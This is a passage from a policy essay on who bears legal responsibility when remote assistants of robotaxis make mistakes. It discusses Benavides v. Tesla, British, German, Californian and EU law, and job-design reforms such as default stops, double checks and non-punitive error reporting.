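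Even a designer that employs its operators may have financial reasons to prefer that a jury blame them. Finding the design defective would cast doubt on every robot in the fleet, not just the one that crashed, and may lead to a recall and further lawsuits. Blaming the employee also makes it less likely that the jury will award punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. In Florida, an employer is liable for punitive damages over an employee's conduct only if its managers took part in it, condoned it or were grossly negligent themselves. The example leaves out punitive damages, which in a real case can be larger than everything else.

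### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV whose two occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

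McGee was in the same position as the private owner in the example. He had to supervise Autopilot, but he wasn't Tesla's employee and Tesla was not legally responsible for his mistakes. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

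The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's one-third share of about $129 million. The other two-thirds, about $86 million, was McGee's share. He had settled with the victims separately, and no ordinary driver could pay that much. If he had been a Tesla employee in one of its robotaxis, Tesla would have owed his share too. Because the jury put most of the blame on the human, the company avoided paying about $86 million in compensation.

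The jury still punished Tesla, awarding punitive damages of more than twice the amount it had excused the company from paying. This result fits poorly with Awad and Levine's prediction that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers. But one verdict is weak evidence, and Tesla had won two trials over Autopilot crashes in California in 2023.

Tesla is trying to overturn the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set it aside in February 2026, and the company appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In a brief supporting the appeal, U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue that the crash resulted from "obvious human error". The plaintiffs had said that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

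- geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. It also says that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms, and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car then on the market would have prevented the crash.

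The point about the accelerator is a good one and explains why the jury blamed McGee more. The argument based on the technology of the time is weaker than it seems. In 2017 General Motors began selling a Cadillac whose Super Cruise system worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face. The same year, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for. Super Cruise would not have stopped a car whose driver was pressing the accelerator. But it wouldn't have been steering on that road, and a driver who has to steer is less likely to look for a phone on the floor. That McGee would have behaved differently is a guess, as such claims always are with automation complacency, but the jury seems to have thought it reasonable.

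The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall from $243 million to about $170 million. If the court removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would pay $42.6 million, less than the $60 million settlement it had rejected, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The appeal still seems to be undecided. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists it as pending and shows nothing newer than the July briefs.

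Remote operators differ from McGee in an important way. A robotaxi company runs the service, and either employs its operators or chooses the firm that does, so it has a much harder time presenting them as strangers who misused its product. For compensation, a remote assistant's mistake will usually cost the company more than a private owner's would. (Some states have given particular companies or suppliers statutory protection from such claims.)

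### What compensation does not cover

An employer can pay for the damage an operator causes, but the operator bears any criminal punishment, which liability insurance does not cover. Vasquez was convicted even though Uber settled. Senior managers usually have a contract or an insurance policy that pays for their lawyers if prosecutors investigate them, but hourly workers seldom do.

A quick settlement can even make things worse for the operator. Sparing the family years of litigation is a very good reason to settle, but it also means there is no civil trial to examine the company's decisions in public. The criminal case is then the only one in which anyone has to defend their conduct. If Uber had not settled with the family after the Tempe crash, the first court to hear detailed evidence about it might have been a civil court, with Uber as the defendant.

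The most likely penalty for an operator is losing the job, because an employer can impose it without going to court. In letters to Senator Markey, the companies describe different responses to an operator's mistake. Aurora says it investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools. Tesla takes the operator off duty for coaching. May Mobility simulates the event for training, counsels the agent and dismisses them if the problem persists or is severe enough. Waymo imposes "instant decertification" and requires retraining before the agent can return to live work.

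Taking agents off live requests after a mistake is sensible, but it would be fairer if Waymo also promised to check whether the question or the picture caused the mistake. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and speed, so a careful agent who asks for a better view may score worse on speed. It is also unclear whether outsourced agents are paid while decertified.

Working abroad can shield operators from some kinds of blame and expose them to others. American prosecutors would have to ask the Philippines to extradite an agent, which is a lot of work for a case about one careless answer. A victim's lawyer would gain nothing by suing someone who earns a few hundred dollars a month. Reporters in Texas are also less likely to find the agent's name, photograph or old criminal record than reporters were to find Vasquez's.

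Philippine law also protects employees better on paper than American law does. An employer there may dismiss someone for neglect only if the neglect is "gross and habitual". Most American workers, including those in Michigan, can lose their jobs over a single mistake or for no reason. But in practice, a Philippine outsourcing firm can take a worker off a client's account and leave them without assignments, and usually without pay, for up to six months. The client can also move the work elsewhere.

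Foreign operators as a group are more exposed to blame, because people can easily attribute any mistake they make to distance or the lack of an American licence, whether or not either contributed. Senator Markey's office raised the licence and the connection even after the Austin error, which a worker in Michigan had made. If a worker in the Philippines had given the same answer, people could easily have blamed the location alone, even though the connection from there adds only about a tenth of a second of delay.

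The political response would then harm people who had made no mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote operators work and what qualifications they need. There may be good reasons for such rules, including security. But if Congress passed them after a crash involving a Filipino agent, every colleague on the same floor could lose their job, even if that agent never went to court.

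## Laws and job designs that assign responsibility in advance

Legislators can decide who is responsible for harm caused by a robot before it happens, when there is no video of an accident and no operator to name. To compare their laws, suppose that an empty robotaxi stops at a pedestrian crossing at dusk because its software cannot classify a shape behind a parked van. A remote assistant receives a picture from the car and has to say whether the crossing is clear. The assistant looks for four seconds and answers "yes", and the car moves off and hits a woman, breaking her leg. The assistant was trained, sober and trying to get it right. One company built the car, runs the service and employs the assistant.

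| Law | Action against the company | Prosecution of the assistant | Who compensates the woman | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2024 Act | Fines, or loss of the car's authorisation | Doubtful, but general safety law might apply | The car's insurer, which can then recover the money | Passed, but the main scheme is not yet running |
| Germany's 2021 law | Loss of its permit, or an administrative fine | Possible, for negligent injury | The vehicle keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | In force |
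| California's 2026 rules | Limits on its fleet, area or hours, or loss of its permit | No obvious offence | The company, if she sues or it settles | In force |
| The EU's new product liability rules | None, since they concern compensation | None | The manufacturer, if the car was defective | Apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping the car safe and lawful when it drives itself. If nobody inside can take over, the journey also needs a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. One company can hold both roles. A minister could suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation over a single traffic infraction. Operators who break their licence requirements can also be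 fined, according to a guide to the Act by the law firm CMS.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the remote assistant no role and no protection. Part 2 protects a "user-in-charge" from prosecution for the way the car drives, but only if they are inside it. The assistant may not need this immunity, because driving offences apply to drivers and the car's equipment was controlling its movement. But the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employees to take reasonable care for people affected by their work, and a prosecutor could try to use it against the assistant. No court appears to have decided whether one careless answer would be enough for a conviction.

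The Act's definition of "autonomously" may protect operators more than its immunity does. A car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A company therefore can't rely, as Uber did, on a worker who watches the road all day to make up for software that would be unsafe without one. That job is the most exposed to automation complacency.

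The Act also gives the person in the driving seat time to respond when the car demands that they take over. They must be able to perceive the warning, and the car must keep driving safely until they have had long enough to respond. They keep their immunity until that period ends. The car must also be able to deal with the situation if they don't respond. By contrast, Rafaela Vasquez, who was in a test car under Arizona law, got an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

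Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024) explains that, under a 2018 statute, insurers pay injured road users first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Injured people therefore don't have to find out whose mistake it was before they are paid.

The toughest criminal penalties are for running a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight, which carries up to two years in prison, or life if the car kills somebody. The offence covers anyone who "causes or permits" such use, so it could apply to a manager. But Parliament left the detail of licensing to regulations, and the licensing provisions in section 13 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* were not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

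*Remote Driving* (2023), by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, proposed that a remote driver should be liable for driving offences like any other driver, but not for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection. It also proposed licensing remote driving companies, banning remote driving from abroad and compensating victims without proof of fault. The liability rule closely follows the control condition and would be a sensible model for remote assistants too. However, the proposals are still only advice, and they don't cover assistants who never drive.

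Germany assigned the duties to a specific role, the technical supervisor. The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must make sure somebody performs these duties and must insure that person as well as the car. The keeper is liable to the victim even if nobody was careless, so the supervisor is unlikely to pay.

Criminal law gives the supervisor less protection. In Germany, anyone who negligently injures another person commits an offence, whether or not they were driving. Companies cannot commit crimes under German law and can receive only an administrative fine. Prosecutors could in principle charge an engineer or a manager over the broken leg, but the case against the supervisor would be the easiest to build, because the statute lists the supervisor's duties and the supervisor gave the last approval. The supervisor's best defence would be that the same statute requires the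 car to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody, and this car failed to do so.

Since 1 December 2025, a German ordinance has also allowed remote driving in a five-year trial. It treats the remote driver as the vehicle's driver, with the same duties. Holding the remote driver responsible is fair when the video feed is clear and the brakes respond, but much less fair when the connection fails.

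### California

California regulates the assistant's job in more detail than Britain does. On 28 April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted what it called the most comprehensive rules in the nation (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Under the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must train and certify each assistant for each type of request, and the assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there. The DMV's deployment rules apply the same standards to cars in commercial service. Assistants need a valid driving licence, but there is no rule about which country must issue it. Companies must record the issuing jurisdiction, which suggests that a Philippine licence is acceptable.

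A comparison of the rules for different workers shows what the DMV expects of each.

| | Safety driver in a test car | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Driving record | Three years with at most minor violations | The same | No requirement |
| Employer must assess fatigue | Working-hours rules for heavy trucks only | Yes | No |
| Must obey traffic law while the software drives | Yes, with a safety exception | No express rule | No express rule |

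The last row matters most for blame. If a safety driver had been sitting in the robotaxi when it drove into the woman, that person would have broken a duty written into the regulations, even though the software was driving, but the assistant who told the car to go would not have. This difference fits the two jobs reasonably well, since the safety driver can see the whole crossing and has a brake. The lack of a fatigue rule for assistants is harder to defend. Aurora's remote staff work twelve-hour shifts, and a tired assistant can misread a picture as easily as a tired remote driver can.

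Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. An officer may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, but the notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent (California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026)). In the example, the software was still driving, so the company would receive the notice despite the assistant's answer. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

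The notice is not a ticket, and the DMV's instructions mention no fine. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. Any penalty has to come through the company's permit. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, and had acted against just two companies. The DMV can now also reduce a fleet's size, service area or hours of operation.

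The DMV can also order a company to put test drivers back in its cars. This may be the safest response to bad software, but it assigns blame oddly, because the company's failure would create a job whose holder must answer for the car's traffic violations. Someone should then check how long those drivers work and what warning they get, because otherwise the regulator will have created a moral crumple zone.

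Koopman suggests something like the points system for human licences, in which repeated dangerous driving would automatically force a company to suspend operations or avoid certain conditions. He argues that a human who had passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no visible penalty from state regulators. One advantage is that points would depend on how the car drove, no matter who had advised it remotely. But they would need adjusting for distance, because a fleet drives millions of miles and would otherwise lose its licence eventually, however well it drove.

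A second Californian law, Senate Bill 1246, covered remote assistants in an earlier version but later dropped them. The spring 2026 version would have required remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States with a California licence, and companies to employ at least one such worker for every three robotaxis (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026)). Applied to Waymo's worldwide fleet of 3,000 cars, that ratio would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill put the same requirements on two very different jobs.

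That objection was sound, but the legislature answered it largely by leaving assistants out. According to its official digest, the law signed on 30 September 2026 applies the location and licence rules only to remote drivers, and the digest mentions no staffing ratio (CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026)). Companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Violations are not crimes, but cities and counties can sue the companies. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician, and $5,000 for other violations. The law takes effect in July 2028 and would not change the outcome for the woman at the crossing.

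### European rules and a promised federal bill

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to trust them too much, disregard their output and stop them. Under Article 26, companies that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for violations fall on companies and can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

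As written, these duties suit remote operators well, but they would not apply directly to the robotaxi. Cars have their own approval system, and the AI Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing rules for cars. The oversight duties could cover some pavement robots and industrial machines. For AI built into such products, they were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

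The new Product Liability Directive could matter more. It treats software as a product, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. It also bars a manufacturer from reducing its liability to the victim by showing that another person's mistake contributed to the harm. If the robotaxi was defective because it should have detected the woman itself, the assistant's wrong answer would not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. That removes much of the financial incentive to blame an operator. In some American states, shifting blame this way can be worth millions, as the earlier division of damages between companies and contractors shows.

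The rule helps only if there was a defect. A company could argue that its car worked properly and that the assistant alone was at fault, leaving the woman to rely on national law. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform its functions. Her lawyer might argue that remote assistance is one, but the text does not mention a human who answers questions. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and cars already on the market stay under the older rules.

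Federal rules on remote operators are still mostly proposals. Senator Markey's office (2026) has said that his bill will set standards for connection delays, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote operators, but the bill does not appear to have become law. In his letter to the federal road safety regulator, Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Senator Markey's office (2026) also argued that an empty car needs much stricter standards for assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel. None of the announced standards would settle who is liable when a remote operator gives a wrong answer. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in February 2026, contained a clause overriding state rules on autonomous vehicles. If Congress passed it in that form, it could override much of what California has written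 about remote operators before anyone had tested those rules.

### What the human is for

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* why rules like these often disappoint. Lawmakers worried about an automated decision tend to add a person to it, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. It can equally have the weaknesses of both, as when a slow, inattentive person supervises a fast, brittle machine. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

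Their remedy begins with defining the person's role. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, acting as an off switch, slowing a decision down, protecting someone's dignity and taking responsibility. Each role requires a different job design. A person who corrects errors needs good information and time, while a person who acts as an off switch needs an alert and a working button. Someone whose role is to be accountable needs only a name and a signature, so a law that assigns this role can create a moral crumple zone by design.

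California's definition of a remote assistant contains two conflicting roles. The assistant gives the car advice "to facilitate trip continuation" or tells it to fall back to a safe stop. At the crossing, the first role favours a quick "yes", while the second favours leaving the car where it is. The rules don't specify which takes priority. A legislature that wanted the assistant to correct errors could add that safety comes first and that the company must supply a view good enough to answer the question. If the view were inadequate, the company would already be in breach before the assistant made a mistake.

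Assigning someone a role by law does not give them the ability to perform it. Even if a statute had declared that assistants exist to prevent collisions, an assistant with a quarter of a second to react would have been useless in Santa Monica. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to regulate the human and the machine as one system. Elish similarly complains that regulators certify the autopilot but never the pilot and autopilot as a pair.

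### Holding the company to a driver's standard

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman propose a simpler rule for compensation in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) and related papers. Under their rule, a computer that is driving would legally owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and its manufacturer would pay if it broke that duty. An injured person's lawyer would not have to find a flaw in the code or show that a better design was possible. The jury would ask whether a reasonably careful human driver would have hit that person.

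The assistant's answer would then matter much less. If I drive over a crossing because my passenger says it is clear, I normally can't escape liability by blaming the passenger, because looking was my job. The same would be true of a manufacturer whose software drove because an assistant said the way was clear. The manufacturer could discipline the assistant or improve the picture the assistant sees, but the woman would still have her claim.

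Widen and Koopman also cover cars in which a human and a computer take turns driving. They would keep the computer's maker responsible for a period after the computer signals the human to take over, and they suggest a minimum of about ten seconds. This would stop a manufacturer from shifting liability to a human who has no time to prevent a crash. Ten seconds may still be too short for someone who has been asleep, and longer than a driver needs on an empty road.

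A car with lasers and radar can detect things in the dark that no driver could, so a human standard seems too lenient if it excuses the car whenever a human would have missed the pedestrian. The woman could still bring an ordinary defect claim over what the lasers should have detected. Human drivers with excellent records still pay when they are negligent, so companies would have a weak case if they objected that a fleet with far fewer crashes than humans should not pay for every clumsy one. The larger limit is that the proposal covers only civil claims, so it would not help a technical supervisor facing a German prosecutor.

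### Why operators should keep some duty

If the company always pays and the notice always goes to the manufacturer, an assistant who doesn't bother to look has little to fear from the law. Damages wouldn't deter them much either, because they could never pay a large award. The argument for personal responsibility therefore has to rest on discipline, licences and, in bad cases, criminal law. The argument is serious because an employer can't see whether a worker is thinking about a picture or clicking through it, and the nine Uber operators who lost their jobs for using phones knew the rule they were breaking. It is also somewhat disrespectful to treat trained adults as if their choices made no difference.

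However, deterrence only affects choices, and many wrong answers are mistakes of perception. The threat of prison may persuade an assistant to put a phone away, but it won't help them tell a wet hose from a shadow. It may even make the service less safe, because a frightened assistant can protect themselves by refusing every request, and a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance.

European aviation law has a workable rule, called "just culture", for deciding when to punish front-line staff. They are not punished for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. If the rule covered remote assistance, an operator could still be punished for working drunk, approving requests without opening the picture or falsifying a record. The assistant at the crossing would have to explain the mistake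 and perhaps retrain. Courts would still have to decide which mistakes amount to gross negligence, and people who know that a woman was hurt will tend to see the missed detail as more obvious than it was.

### Changing the job

Laws can assign responsibility to someone who lacks the control and knowledge that fair blame requires. Changes to the job can supply some of both, but the evidence for these changes varies a good deal.

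Stopping by default should be safer because a car that stays still until it has a good answer gives the operator time, which a moving car often can't. That time is a large part of control. Direct evidence from robotaxis is mixed. The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus, but the extra time did not prevent the wrong answer.

Stopping by default also causes problems, and it restores control only where there are enough people to answer the cars' requests. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat these intersections as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation, and that the surge of requests created a backlog. SEIU California, the union that sponsored Senate Bill 1246, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that there were more than 1,500 stoppages, that cars blocked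 fire engines and ambulances, and that some emergency staff waited 53 minutes on the phone.

**Authority to refuse.** Letting remote assistants answer "I can't tell" and leave the car where it is gives them a real choice when they might otherwise have to guess "yes" or "no". Refusing must also affect the outcome, which it could not do in the drone experiment, and it must carry no penalty, which is doubtful if the employer measures speed, as Waymo does. Oil companies have long given workers authority to stop a dangerous job. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig had that authority in 2010, but nobody stopped the work before the blowout. California now requires that remote assistants be able to stop a car. It would be useful to know how often they do so and whether those who do it most get worse performance ratings.

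For risky answers, such as one that would send a car past a school bus, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. The second assistant might catch a mistake, and would also add information if they had a different view of the scene. The check helps less if both assistants see the same picture.

Suppose that out of 100,000 such questions, 50 come with a picture that would mislead anybody, and each assistant also makes 100 random mistakes. One assistant alone would give 150 dangerous answers. If two assistants must agree, their random mistakes almost never coincide, but both still get the 50 questions with misleading pictures wrong. The second assistant therefore removes about two-thirds of the dangerous answers. Giving that assistant the view from a different camera might prevent more of them than adding a third assistant.

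Hospitals have tried this with medicines, which two nurses often check before giving. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed the research and found too little good evidence to conclude that double checking reduces errors. A likely weakness is that the second nurse often knows what the first decided, and each may also rely on the other. For robotaxis, the second assistant should therefore answer without seeing the first answer, and the company should record both.

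**Records of what the operator saw.** A saved picture lets others check later what the assistant could see, though it doesn't give the assistant any more information at the time. At the crossing, it would show whether the woman was visible. Without it, investigators will know only that the assistant answered "yes" and that an injury followed, so the answer will look careless. The dispute about which phone Vasquez was looking at shows that such details can matter a great deal years later.

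California requires companies to describe to the DMV what data they share with remote assistants, and the average and maximum delays. These descriptions cover the system in general, and the published rules for assistants don't require companies to keep a record of what the assistant saw when giving each answer. Adding that requirement would cost little. But whoever holds the record can also decide how to show it. The California Assembly Transportation Committee recalls that Cruise lost its permit after claims that it had paused a video for officials before the part in which its car dragged a pedestrian. An outside body and the operator's lawyer should both be able to obtain the full record. Otherwise it will mostly serve as evidence against the operator, because only the company will know everything in it.

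**Reporting errors without punishment.** On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others describe their mistakes, and NASA removes their names. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA runs the system because pilots were unwilling to report their mistakes to the regulator, which could punish them.

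There is good evidence that protecting people who report their errors leads to more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who did so, and Naviair, the country's air traffic service, says reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. It is much harder to show that reporting prevents crashes, because flying became far safer over the same decades for many reasons. A rise in reports alone also doesn't show whether people became more honest or made more mistakes.

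Remote operators' reports can tell engineers and managers about problems they may not know about. For example, an assistant might nearly approve a bad manoeuvre because a van hid half the crossing. If the assistant reports it, the next one may get a better view, and a manager who ignores the report can no longer plead ignorance. No public reporting scheme of this kind seems to exist for robotaxi assistants. Waymo's "instant decertification" for mistakes, whatever its merits, gives its agents a strong reason not to report the ones nobody noticed.

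A robotaxi version would need an independent host, protection for contractors abroad as well as employees, a way for competing companies to share warnings, and somebody to act on those warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations, and Koopman lists six for which the board rated federal transport officials' responses unacceptable.
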